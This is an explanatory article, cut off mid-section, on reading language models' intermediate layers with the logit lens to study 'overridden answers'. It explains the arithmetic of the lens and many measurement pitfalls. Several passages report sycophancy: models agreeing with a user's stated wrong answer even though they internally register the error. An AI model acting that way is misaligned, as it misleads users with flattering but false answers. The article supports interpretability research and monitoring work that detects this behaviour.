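# Reading overridden answers in language models with the logit lens

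## The logit lens and what counts as an overridden answer

The logit lens is a method for reading the intermediate steps of a language model as words. A language model writes one piece of text at a time. For each piece, it passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and then scores the possible continuations. The lens applies this scoring step to the internal state partway up the stack, as if the model had to answer at that point. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. Researchers have since used it to study a kind of failure in which another answer overrides one the model could give before it reaches the output. For example, a model may agree with a user's wrong opinion although it answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion, or it may give a date it learned in training instead of the correct date from a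 document in the prompt.

### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers Canberra. Someone else asks the same question but adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", and the model answers Sydney. Canberra is the *stored answer*, the one the model gives from its training when the prompt doesn't suggest one. Sydney is the *prompted answer*, the one the prompt states, demonstrates or implies.

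Almost every large language model today is a transformer, a type of neural network that begins by splitting the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Names are often split into several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that one Llama model needs four for "Colosseum". Researchers usually avoid this problem by picking questions with one-token answers or having the model reply with an option letter. We assume here that "Canberra" and "Sydney" take one token each. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model that nostalgebraist studied, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers.

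The vectors pass through 48 layers in this GPT-2. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives 12 to 96 or more as the usual range. Each layer contains attention heads and a sublayer called the feed-forward layer. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, turns the matches into weights, and returns a weighted sum of information from those positions. Only attention heads can carry "Sydney" from the user's remark to the position where the answer has to appear. The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in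 which heads route information and feed-forward layers transform it and often retrieve facts. This suggests that feed-forward layers supply much of "Canberra" and heads bring in "Sydney", but this is only a tendency, and the heads do not all behave alike.

Both parts *add* their output to the vector they received. The running total at a given position is the residual stream, and after layer l it equals

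h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

h_l is the original token vector plus everything the heads and feed-forward layers have added so far. Layers can only add to this sum, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding a vector that points the opposite way.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, which keeps its numbers in a standard range, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row produces that token's score, called its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if Sydney's logit is 2 higher than Canberra's, Sydney is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. A complete run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass, and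 each pass produces one new token.

### Reading a layer early

The logit lens applies those closing steps to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its unembedding matrix, so the method adds no parameters and needs no training. The lens skips every layer after l, which *U-Space* (2026) describes as implicitly treating those layers as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged.

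Repeating the reading at every layer gives a *layer trajectory*, which is an answer's score, rank or probability from the first layer to the last. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) builds trajectories for multiple-choice questions by ranking the logits of the four option tokens from 1 to 4 at each layer. For the Australian question, both cities might rank in the thousands at layer 5, with Canberra leading at layer 20 and Sydney leading from layer 28 to the end. Real trajectories often don't follow this pattern.

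nostalgebraist came to the idea by noticing that GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn incoming tokens into vectors and to turn the last vectors into scores, so that the matrix works as a dictionary between the two. Vectors at the bottom of the stack make sense in this dictionary as input words, and those at the top make sense as predictions. What about the output of the 12th layer, or the 33rd? nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed each layer's top guess at each position. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Further up came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, though some positions skipped a phase. After "an aut" the model passed through "oreceptor" on its way to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it passed through "million" and settled on a comma, when the text in fact continued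 with "billion". In most cases the model's eventual choice already ranked high by the middle layers, even where it did not yet lead.

The post also compared the model's intermediate states with its input and final output using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. After the first layer, the state already looked more like the output than like the input, and it then approached the output smoothly. nostalgebraist speculated that GPT-2 immediately converts input words into predictions of the next word and refines them in the remaining layers. Two readers objected that the measure is not symmetric. When nostalgebraist ran the comparison from the input side, the change after the first layer was much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000. The idea of gradual refinement has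 held up better than the claim that the input vanishes.

A smaller example in the post matters more for overridden answers. The prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it, stopping just before "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the missing word, but the lens ranked it low at that position until the last few layers. At the word's first occurrence, the lens showed that the model preserved it unusually well. An attention head apparently copied it to the later position only in the late layers. An answer can thus be available to the model while the lens shows almost no sign of it at the position where the model has to predict it.

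A network could rotate its vectors between one layer and the next and still compute exactly the same function, but the logit lens would then fail. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to its input, which tends to keep all the vectors in the same coordinates, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are reasons to expect partial success, and nostalgebraist claimed only that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, could not get plausible intermediate predictions from GPT-Neo or BLOOM with the plain logit lens.

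### When one answer overrides another

An *override* occurs when a model outputs one answer although another leads in the logit lens readings at some layers, or would lead without a competing influence. In the first case, a single trajectory shows the override, as when Canberra leads at layer 20 but the model outputs Sydney. In the second case, the overridden answer may never lead. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when a user states a wrong opinion, the Llama model examined never forms a strong preference for the correct option at any layer, though it does when the opinion is absent. Here "overridden" means that the user's opinion stopped the correct answer from developing, which can only be seen by comparing the readings with those for the same prompt without the opinion.

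Overrides can go in two directions. In one, the prompt overrides a stored answer, as when the user's remark changes the model's answer from Canberra to Sydney. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives way to a user's opinion like this. A prompt can also override a stored answer without a user's opinion, for instance when it contains worked examples with false answers and the model then gives a false answer too.

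In the other direction, a learned habit overrides what the prompt says. Suppose the prompt is a story in which the Australian parliament has moved to Sydney, and the model is asked for the capital in the story. If it answers Canberra, it is following its training rather than the text. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) gives an example from question answering with retrieved documents, where models favour 1979 as the year the right to buy scheme began although the document in the prompt says 1980. The habit need not be a fact, since a model can also give the familiar ending of a proverb whose last word has been changed in the prompt. The definition of an override does not depend on which answer is true. Canberra is Australia's real capital, even though it is the wrong answer to the question about the story.

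Researchers often call such a habit a *prior*. In statistics, the word means a probability assigned before seeing the evidence. Here it more loosely means a tendency to produce a certain continuation, learned in training and so present before the model reads the prompt. Priors differ in strength. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) used the popularity of a fact's subject as a proxy for how firmly a model had learned the fact. When the prompt and the trained knowledge could both affect the answer, the odds that a model followed the prompt fell by 31–40% for each unit increase in log-popularity. The Llama model in that study followed the prompt in about 85% of cases when its certainty was low and 54% when it was high.

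The pull toward the prompt is also a prior in this sense, because a model has to learn to copy names from earlier text and to go along with what users say, just as it has to learn that Canberra is a capital. When two such tendencies compete, both write to the same residual stream during the same forward pass. Some heads and feed-forward layers add vectors that raise Canberra's logit, others add vectors that raise Sydney's, and the final scores reflect the total. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this competition between recalling a fact and repeating a false statement from the prompt.

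However, a plain sum may be too simple. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes "arbitration" between stored knowledge and context, and identifies a general vector that controls the trade-off across 27 kinds of factual relation. If a model has something like a switch, it could select one answer before the other gains a meaningful score. That would fit the finding of Wang and colleagues better than a late reversal does.

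### Why the difference matters, and how to test for it

A user cannot tell whether a model gave a wrong answer because it lacked the fact or because it overrode the correct answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, concludes from experiments on twelve open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that sycophantic models register the user's error and agree anyway, rather than failing to detect it. Missing knowledge and overridden answers need different fixes. A model that lacks a fact needs to get it from more training or from a document. If the correct answer was present and then lost, it may be enough to stop whatever suppressed it, and Ma and colleagues base their correction method on that idea. A monitor might also flag replies where a strong candidate answer disappeared in the late layers, without needing to know the right answer.

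All of this assumes that the top-ranked token at a layer is the model's answer at that point. Barez and colleagues caution that decoded tokens show at most what information can be recovered from a vector, and the model may not use that information. When Canberra ranks first for two layers, the model might have chosen it as the answer, or might only be retrieving a series of Australian cities.

So researchers look for evidence beyond a single trajectory. The easiest method is to compare *matched prompts*, which differ only in the influence under study. One prompt asks for the capital, the other asks the same thing with the remark about Sydney, and any gap between the two trajectories is due to the remark. *Head attribution* measures how much one head's output raises or lowers the score of each city. Its results may not hold across models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*,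 Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

Interventions test whether a component matters to the output. In *ablation*, the researcher removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. In *activation patching*, the researcher takes an internal vector from one run, such as the one without the remark, puts it into the run with the remark, and checks whether the answer returns to Canberra. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) summarizes an early result that false worked examples derail predictions only after a critical layer. This result made such experiments attractive because it suggested that removing later computation might restore the right answer.

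Researchers can also read the same vectors with other decoders. The *tuned lens* adds a learned correction for each layer, and the *Jacobian lens* first maps the vector forward using that layer's average effect on the final layer. When the decoders disagree, at least one gives a misleading reading of the layer.

The most demanding test is a *positive control*, a case in which the hidden answer is known in advance. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), AI agents committed to an answer and the intermediate fact behind it before other agents pressed them to change the answer. When an agent gave in, the experimenters therefore knew which fact to look for in its layers. Without a positive control, a trajectory that never shows Canberra could mean either that the model had lost the answer or that the lens couldn't read it.

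## What the layer readings compute and how they can mislead

Each point on a layer trajectory is only the result of a matrix multiplication, and quite different events inside a model can produce the same curve. A curve on which Canberra leads for several layers before Sydney overtakes it is therefore not enough to conclude that the two answers competed inside the model and Sydney won. The arithmetic is simple enough to work through by hand.

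### The score gap as a sum

Written out from the bottom, the residual stream at the position where the model has to answer is

h_l = h_0 + (a_1 + f_1) + (a_2 + f_2) + … + (a_l + f_l),

where h_0 is the original token vector, and a_j and f_j are layer j's attention and feed-forward outputs. Each a_j is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads, so the stream splits exactly into one vector per head and one per feed-forward layer, plus h_0. The terms still depend on each other. In the notation of Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, every layer's output is a function of the stream below it, so removing layer 3's output also changes what layer 4 and all later layers add.

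The lens then normalises this vector. Llama and Qwen models use RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g:

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h_1² + … + h_n²) / n).

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Call Canberra A and Sydney B, and let w_A and w_B be their rows in the unembedding matrix. The gap between their logits at layer l is

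gap_l = d · h_l / RMS(h_l), with d = g ⊙ (w_A − w_B).

Putting in the sum gives

gap_l = (d·h_0 + d·a_1 + d·f_1 + … + d·a_l + d·f_l) / RMS(h_l).

The numerator is the raw gap, a running total to which every head and feed-forward layer adds a positive or negative number. Because the denominator is always positive, A leads B whenever the raw gap is positive, however long the vector is.

The gap between A and B shrinks, and their probabilities move closer together, when content unrelated to either makes the vector longer. Scaling the whole vector has no effect, because the vector and its RMS grow by the same factor, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows. Suppose a toy model's stream has three coordinates, which are the raw scores of A, B and some other word. All gains are 1, and the unembedding matrix copies the coordinates unchanged. For the vector (2, 1, 0), the RMS is 1.29,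 the gap is 1/1.29 = 0.77, and A is 2.2 times as probable as B. For (2, 1, 10), the raw gap is still 1, but the RMS is 5.92, so the gap shrinks to 0.17 and A is only 1.2 times as probable as B.

Real models contain neurons that work this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B whose output lies mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. They hardly favour any particular word, but they change the length of the vector and so sharpen or flatten the whole probability distribution. When Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues retrained GPT-2 models to work without this division by length (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025), the neurons became inactive.

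GPT-2 uses an older variant, layer normalisation, which also subtracts the vector's mean and adds a learned bias β at the end. The bias contributes a fixed amount, (w_A − w_B)·β, which does not shrink as the vector grows, so the vector's length can decide which answer leads when the two are nearly tied. In both variants, the plain sum also requires a "pre-norm" design, in which each layer normalises a copy of its input, not the stream itself. Older "post-norm" designs normalise the stream after every addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a post-norm chess-playing network, had to extend the lens to account for all the later normalisations.

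*LLM Microscope* (2025) and Barez and colleagues give the lens as W_U h_l, with no normalisation. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the residual stream's norm in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. If the code follows the unnormalised formula literally, an answer can seem to become more certain just because the vector gets longer. Leaving out the normalisation gains can also change which answer leads, since they are part of d. Trajectories computed with and without normalisation are therefore not comparable.

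Head attribution uses the same sum. It takes one term, such as the part of d·a_j that comes from a single head, and divides it by the final RMS. This is an approximation, because removing the head would also change the RMS. Suppose a late layer adds (0, 3, 0) to the toy vector (2, 1, 0). The gap falls from 0.77 to −0.77, a drop of 1.55, but attribution with the final RMS of 2.58 gives a drop of only 1.16. For the heads of GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that the discrepancy averaged about 49% of the size of the true direct effect. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that normalises the layer's output by itself. Taken literally, this formula is worse, because it would give a layer that adds 0.001 to B's score the same attribution as one that adds 3.

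The readings also miss effects that act through later layers. For example, a head in layer 5 might write a vector that raises no city's score but that a head in layer 20 uses to retrieve "Canberra". The vector's term in the sum is zero at layer 5, although the answer depends on it. Chen and colleagues describe the logit lens as the crudest of a family of approximations because it omits how later layers respond to the vector. Adding a first-order term brought the readings closer to the output in the GPT models they tested.

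### Outcompeted, erased or moved

The toy model can show three kinds of event that researchers may want to tell apart. In each, a single late layer changes the stream.

| Event | Before | Late layer adds | After | Raw gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is outcompeted | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (2, 4, 0) | 1, then −2 |
| A is erased | (2, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 1, then −2 |
| Coordinates change | (0, 1, 2) | (2, 0, −2) | (2, 1, 0) | −1, then 1 |

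When B outcompetes A, everything that supported A is still in the stream but B has more support, whereas when the layer erases A, none of A's score remains. Before normalisation the gap is −2 in both cases, so the gap alone doesn't show whether A was outcompeted or erased. After normalisation the gaps are −0.77 and −1.73, but they differ only because the vectors differ in length, and unrelated content can remove that difference. If each vector had a fourth coordinate that the unembedding matrix ignores, equal to 0 in the outcompeted case and 4 in the erased case, the normalised gaps would be equal again.

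Comparing A with a neutral word as well as with B helps distinguish outcompeting from erasure. In the toy model, A is still 2 points above the neutral word after B outcompetes it, but level with the neutral word after the erasure. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) defined a more direct test, the projection ratio, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. If a component wrote the vector b and the stream is now h, the ratio is h·b / ‖b‖², the share of b that is still present. For b = (2, 0, 0), it is 1 in the outcompeted case and 0 in the erased one.

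Janiak and colleagues found a real case of erasure in a small four-layer model. One head in the bottom layer wrote a vector that stayed almost fully in the residual stream until six of the eight heads two layers up removed about 90% of it. Most of the erasure disappeared when the researchers stopped those heads from reading the vector, so the removal depended on their reading it. By the standard calculation, the bottom head also appeared to raise the scores of certain words, including "bottom" after "either on the top or on the", and it appeared to do so even on unrelated text. The boost was a side effect of the direction in which the head wrote, and later heads removed it. An answer that leads in early layers and then vanishes could likewise be left over from intermediate computation and never have been a candidate answer.

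This is one head in a tiny model, so we can't infer from it how common erasure is. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* gives a reason to expect that answers are outcompeted more often than they are erased. To cancel a vector, a later layer has to write its exact opposite, but because of the normalisation, it can easily outweigh old content by writing new content that is a little larger. At 4.5% growth per layer, a vector that stays unchanged for 20 layers loses about 59% of its weight relative to the rest of the stream.

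The logit lens is more misleading in the last row of the table. There, the third coordinate holds the evidence for A from the start, but the unembedding matrix maps that coordinate to some other word. A late layer moves the evidence to the first coordinate. The lens therefore shows B ahead of A and then A ahead of B, which looks like a late correction.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured such a change in a transformer that classifies particle jets from physics experiments. The study compared the lens with probes, which are small classifiers trained to extract a given piece of information from a layer's vectors. The score was AUC, for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. At one late block the lens score jumped by 0.862, but the probes had already found the class information in earlier layers, so the jump came from the vectors realigning with the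 output rather than from new information. Since AUC can't exceed 1, the lens must have scored below 0.14 just before the jump, which means it was ranking the classes backwards. In a language model, a reading like that would look like a preference for the wrong answer.

Language models show signs of the same problem. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), plain decoding of the middle layers was right only 5–8% of the time, against 30–36% with a learned correction for each layer. Sometimes the content never reaches the output coordinates. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) studied a Qwen3 model that miscounts items in a text, even though probes recovered the correct count from its vectors almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). However, the probes read the positions where the items appear, while the model's answer comes from the last position.

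### Rank, probability and margin

Even if the coordinates stay fixed, researchers have to turn thousands of logits per layer into a number they can plot. They usually display a grid of layers and positions with the top token in each cell. As Lincroft and colleagues note, they also show one number, such as the token's probability, its rank or the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. Because each cell shows only the top token, the grid would not show Canberra in second place.

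An answer's *rank* is its place when the lens sorts the tokens by logit. Ranks are easy to compare between layers and don't depend on the length of the vector, but they don't show how far apart the logits are. A jump in rank at one layer doesn't establish that the layer retrieved the fact, although Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that if "Paris" jumps from rank 100 to rank 1 at layer 14, that layer's heads or feed-forward part are responsible for retrieving it. If the 99 tokens above "Paris" lie within half a logit of it, a rise of 0.6 is enough for the whole jump. The layer could also have lowered the competitors, or moved content that an earlier layer had retrieved.

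*Probability* takes distances into account, but it also depends on the length of the vector and on which tokens are included in the total. If option letter A has 0.06% of the probability over the full vocabulary and letter B has 0.02%, the model is not close to answering with either. Restricting the same reading to those two letters gives A 75%. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which tested language models as fake-news detectors, reported both full-vocabulary and restricted probabilities. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. The two versions agreed closely on all large effects, but the sign of one small effect depended on which version was used, and the study based no claim on it.

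The *margin* is the difference between the logits of two chosen answers. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general shift towards city names, cancels out, but the margin still includes any preference for one of the words that is unrelated to the question. For example, if "Sydney" is much more common than "Canberra" in the training text, its logit may be higher at many layers even when nothing in the prompt favours it.

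To remove such a preference, researchers take two matched prompts and subtract one margin from the other at each layer. Suppose that at layer 10 the margin of Canberra over Sydney is −1 both with and without the user's remark. The difference is 0, so the remark has had no effect yet, and Sydney leads for some other reason. If at layer 20 the margin is 4 without the remark and 1 with it, the difference is −3. The remark has helped Sydney, but Canberra leads under both prompts. A *difference of margins* can therefore show that the remark had an influence without showing that it overrode an answer.

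Deng (2026) used this measure in *Wrong Before Right* on 278 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in something like a negation, which swaps the correct answer. The sign of the measured difference at the last layer gives the model's decision. Deng summarised each trajectory by its deepest excursion towards the wrong answer between 25% and 90% of the model's depth, and by the last layer whose sign disagrees with the output, which is an estimate of when the model commits. Both are sensitive to noise. The deepest excursion can never be negative, so random variation alone produces some "dip", and a single noisy late layer can delay the estimated commitment.

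Subtracting the readings of matched prompts does not remove errors caused by coordinates that change between layers, because both readings come through the same unsuitable decoder. For the Llama model, the logit lens gave an average dip of 0.72. When Deng transplanted the mid-layer vectors into a neutral prompt and let the model compute its prediction from there, the dip was only 0.023.

### Measures over whole distributions and datasets

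The *KL divergence* compares all the token probabilities of two matched prompts at a layer. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over every token x, and it is zero only if they are identical. It doesn't show which tokens became more likely, so a large value could mean that the remark made "Sydney" more likely, or that it made the model more likely to open with "Yes". It also depends heavily on confidence. If only two answers are possible and the remark turns a logit gap of 0.1 in favour of A into the same gap in favour of B, the divergence is 0.005. With a gap of 2, the divergence is 1.52, about 300 times as much, although the more likely answer changes in both cases. Low divergence in early layers may only mean that the lens produces flat distributions there.

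Models often favour one label whatever the input. *Calibrated accuracy* corrects for this. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used it to study false worked examples. With two labels, a reading counts as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. With k labels, the threshold is the (k−1)/k quantile, so with four labels the probability has to be in the top quarter of that label's values. The method assumes all labels are equally common.

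Calibration can recover information that a plain comparison misses. Imagine a layer that gives the label "True" a probability of 0.9 for every true statement and 0.8 for every false one. The leading label is always "True", so plain accuracy is 50%. But true statements score above the median for "True" (0.9), and false statements score above the median for "False" (0.2), so calibrated accuracy is 100%. A model that stopped at this layer would still call every false statement true. High calibrated accuracy therefore shows that a layer's scores distinguish true statements from false ones, but not that the right answer had the highest probability. Without calibration, Halawi and colleagues found that the early layers were much noisier and some were no better than guessing, but stopping early still beat running the full model on most datasets.

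For multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues designed the *Decision Score*, which rescales the four option logits at every layer to run from 0 to 1:

DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The length of the vector has practically no effect on the score, which makes it convenient for comparing layers. The price is that it discards confidence. The logits (5, 4.9, 1, 0) and (0.05, 0.049, 0.01, 0) both give the scores (1, 0.98, 0.2, 0). Yet if we turn the logits into probabilities over the four options, the leading one has about 52% with the first set and 26% with the second, which is hardly more than the 25% of a blind guess.

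Even at a layer that contains only noise, the Decision Score gives one option a 1 and another a 0. An option's score can also change because of an option that isn't being studied. With logits (3, 2, 1, 0) for options A to D, B scores 0.67. If D's logit drops to −3 and the others stay the same, B's score rises to 0.83. The Decision Score ignores confidence while the KL divergence depends on it, so the score can shift several layers before the divergence does, even when both measures follow a single gradual change. A delay between the two curves is therefore weak evidence for two separate stages of processing.

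### Searching over layers

Researchers studying overrides often check whether the correct answer led at *any* layer before the model gave a wrong one, and some count how often that happened. The correct answer can easily lead at some layer by chance. If the leader among four options were picked at random, independently at each of ten layers, the correct option would lead at none of them with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so it would lead at least once 94% of the time. A researcher could conclude that the model had the right answer and lost it in nearly every case, even though the readings contained no information.

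Real layers aren't independent, since most of each layer's stream carries over from the layer below. This leaves fewer chances for the correct option to lead by luck, but it can still happen. Even three independent draws would put the correct option in the lead at least once 58% of the time. Trying several positions, spellings or measures adds more chances.

The control is to make the same count for matched wrong answers. When the user suggests B and the model outputs B, the researcher counts how often the correct option A led at some layer, and how often C and D each did on the same questions. If A led at some layer in 70% of the questions and C and D each did in 60%, the evidence for a lost correct answer is the 10-point difference, not the 70%. The wrong answers have to be about as common and as closely related to the question as the right one, because a lens may rank "Canberra" above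 "Oslo" merely because Canberra is associated with Australia. Requiring a lead over several consecutive layers also helps, as does choosing the layer on one half of the questions and testing it on the other.

Choosing the layer with the largest average effect needs a correction too. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) patched vectors into each of a model's 32 layers to find which ones mattered, and used a permutation test to make this correction. The test randomly flips the sign of each item's effect, using the same flip at all layers, and records the largest statistic at any layer. Repeating this many times shows how large the highest statistic tends to be by chance, and the real peak has to exceed that. Without a correction for selection and for related items, the study would have reported three wrong locations. The same test would work for peaks in a lens trajectory.

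*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which applied the logit lens to models trained to have a hidden quirk, shows how much the choice of layer can matter. In a 16-layer OLMo model, the readings at layer 7 were at or below the noise level in all but one condition, where they were still about ten times weaker than at layers 14 and 15. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) looked only at the last ten layers of its models, where the decoded text was legible in examples. Restricting the layers in this way is sensible if researchers do it before they compare the conditions.

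*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns more generally that several popular interpretability methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper argues for testing every finding against a specific alternative. For an override, one such alternative is that any plausible option would have led at some layer.

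### Longer answers and option letters

All the measures so far assume that an answer is one token. If a model splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", the lens at the answer position can only show "Can", which also begins "Canada" and many ordinary sentences.

One solution is to feed the model the answer token by token and add up the log-probabilities:

log P(answer) = log P(first token) + log P(second token given the first) + …

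With the lens, researchers can score a multi-token answer at any layer by reading each position in turn and adding the tokens' log probabilities. But longer answers usually get lower totals, and dividing by the number of tokens can overcorrect. Suppose a layer gives "Can" a probability of 0.10, "berra" after "Can" 0.98, and the single token "Sydney" 0.12. Sydney has the higher total, −2.12 against −2.32, but Canberra has the higher average per token, −1.16, because "berra" is so easy to predict after "Can". Deng used totals and compared them between matched prompts, so that the effect of length cancels.

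In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) generated candidate phrases from the prompt and the first tokens that a lens suggests. They then had the model produce a vector for each candidate and compared it with the original vector. On 2,400 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, this method had a top-ten score of 36.6% or 54.5%, depending on the lens, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. Because the candidates come partly from the prompt, a plausible phrase may reach the list even if the layer didn't contain it.

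Scoring option letters avoids the problem of long answers, but it measures something different from scoring the answer's word. To output "B", a model has to select Canberra and also connect it to its letter in the prompt. A layer may represent Canberra before any layer has made that connection, and the lens would then give all four letters nearly equal scores. Scoring the word can also mislead, since "Sydney" may score highly just because the model is processing the user's remark.

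Deng compared measurements on option labels with measurements on full answer phrases, using 96 short stories with two answer options. The wrong-way excursions in the middle layers were about five times as large on the phrases as on the labels (1.15 and 0.98 for the two models, against 0.19 and 0.22). The method of measuring answers also affected how capable the models seemed. The Llama model solved 54% of the pairs when it wrote its answer freely and 85% when Deng compared the probabilities of the answer phrases, while the Qwen model improved only from 69% to 72%. Even if a trajectory of option letters never favours the correct one, the model may have had the answer without yet linking it to a letter.

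## Readings when a user or an example states a wrong answer

A user's remark or a faulty example can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. Researchers mostly study this with matched prompts for multiple-choice questions, comparing the scores of the option letters layer by layer. To interpret the difference, we first need to know how these scores change across layers when nobody suggests an answer.

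### How option letters emerge without pressure

*The Hard Decision Layer* tracked how the letters A to D ranked across the layers of four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four datasets. In the lower layers, the top-ranked letter was correct about 25% of the time, the same as guessing. Then, at one layer, the model's eventual answer moved sharply up the ranking. In Qwen3-4B this happened at layer 25 of 36, and accuracy on everyday-knowledge questions was 26% before that layer and 87% after it. In Llama-3.1-8B it happened at layer 18 of 32 on three of the datasets and at layer 23 on the fourth, which has graduate-level questions.

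The position of this layer hardly depended on the task. It stayed the same with three or five options instead of four, and extra training on thousands of similar questions moved it in only one of eight cases. The jump was less distinct when the options were labelled with Roman numerals.

"Hard decision" is too strong a term for what happens in Llama. The study defines the decision layer as the one with the largest improvement in the average rank of the eventual answer, so every model has one, even if its answer emerges gradually. At Llama's layer 18, the eventual answer had an average rank of 1.97 out of 4 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam benchmark. The readings also cover only the capital letters, so they could miss the same choice held as "b" or "second".

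In the lower half of a model like Llama, logit lens readings of the answer letters are close to noise whether or not a user has stated an opinion. The lens can show a correct letter being overtaken only if the user's opinion takes effect in layers after the letters become readable.

### A wrong opinion before the question

Wang and colleagues (AAAI 2026) added a wrong opinion to questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. They tested seven models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, OLMoE, OPT, Falcon and Pythia. The plain prompt contained the question and an instruction to reply with one letter. The opinion prompt added a sentence at the start, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that named one of the three wrong options at random. On average the models chose the user's letter 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

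These rates include questions that a model gets wrong anyway, so not every agreement is an override. A model that guessed at random would match the user's letter on a quarter of the questions.

Wang and colleagues read the layers of Llama and Qwen using their Decision Score, which rescales the four option logits to run from 0 to 1. In Llama's first ten layers, the scores were similar with and without the user's opinion, and neither the correct letter nor the user's stood out. The scores diverged at around layers 16 to 19, with the correct letter moving ahead under the plain prompt and the user's letter moving ahead under the opinion prompt. *The Hard Decision Layer* found that Llama's letters become readable in the same range. In Qwen, the scores diverged at about layer 22.

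In the opinion run, Canberra never gains a strong lead, so the user's opinion appears to keep it from building one rather than overwrite it later. The paper's abstract calls the effect a "structural override of learned knowledge", which suggests instead that Canberra leads for several layers before Sydney overtakes it.

Even prevention doesn't follow from this curve alone, because the curve averages over questions. When the user also stated a level of expertise, Llama chose the right letter on about 42% of the questions and the user's letter on 46–49%. If it firmly chose the right letter on some questions and the user's on others, the correct letter's average score would stay in the middle, although no single question had a middling score. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) reports a case where averaging probably had this effect. When a user forcefully asserted a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B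 switched from right to wrong on 44% of the questions, yet the wrong letter did not clearly lead from any layer onward in the averaged lens readings.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, avoided this mixture. They kept only science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly under the plain prompt and wrongly once the user named a wrong letter. At each layer, they converted the lens's logits for the four letters into probabilities that sum to one. All four stayed near 25% up to layer 16 in both runs. After that, the correct letter rose sharply in the plain run and the user's letter did so in the opinion run. So on average, the correct letter had no visible lead in the opinion run before the user's letter rose. This is better evidence for prevention than the original curve, although an average could still hide a minority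 of questions on which the correct letter led for a layer or two.

### Where the opinion takes effect

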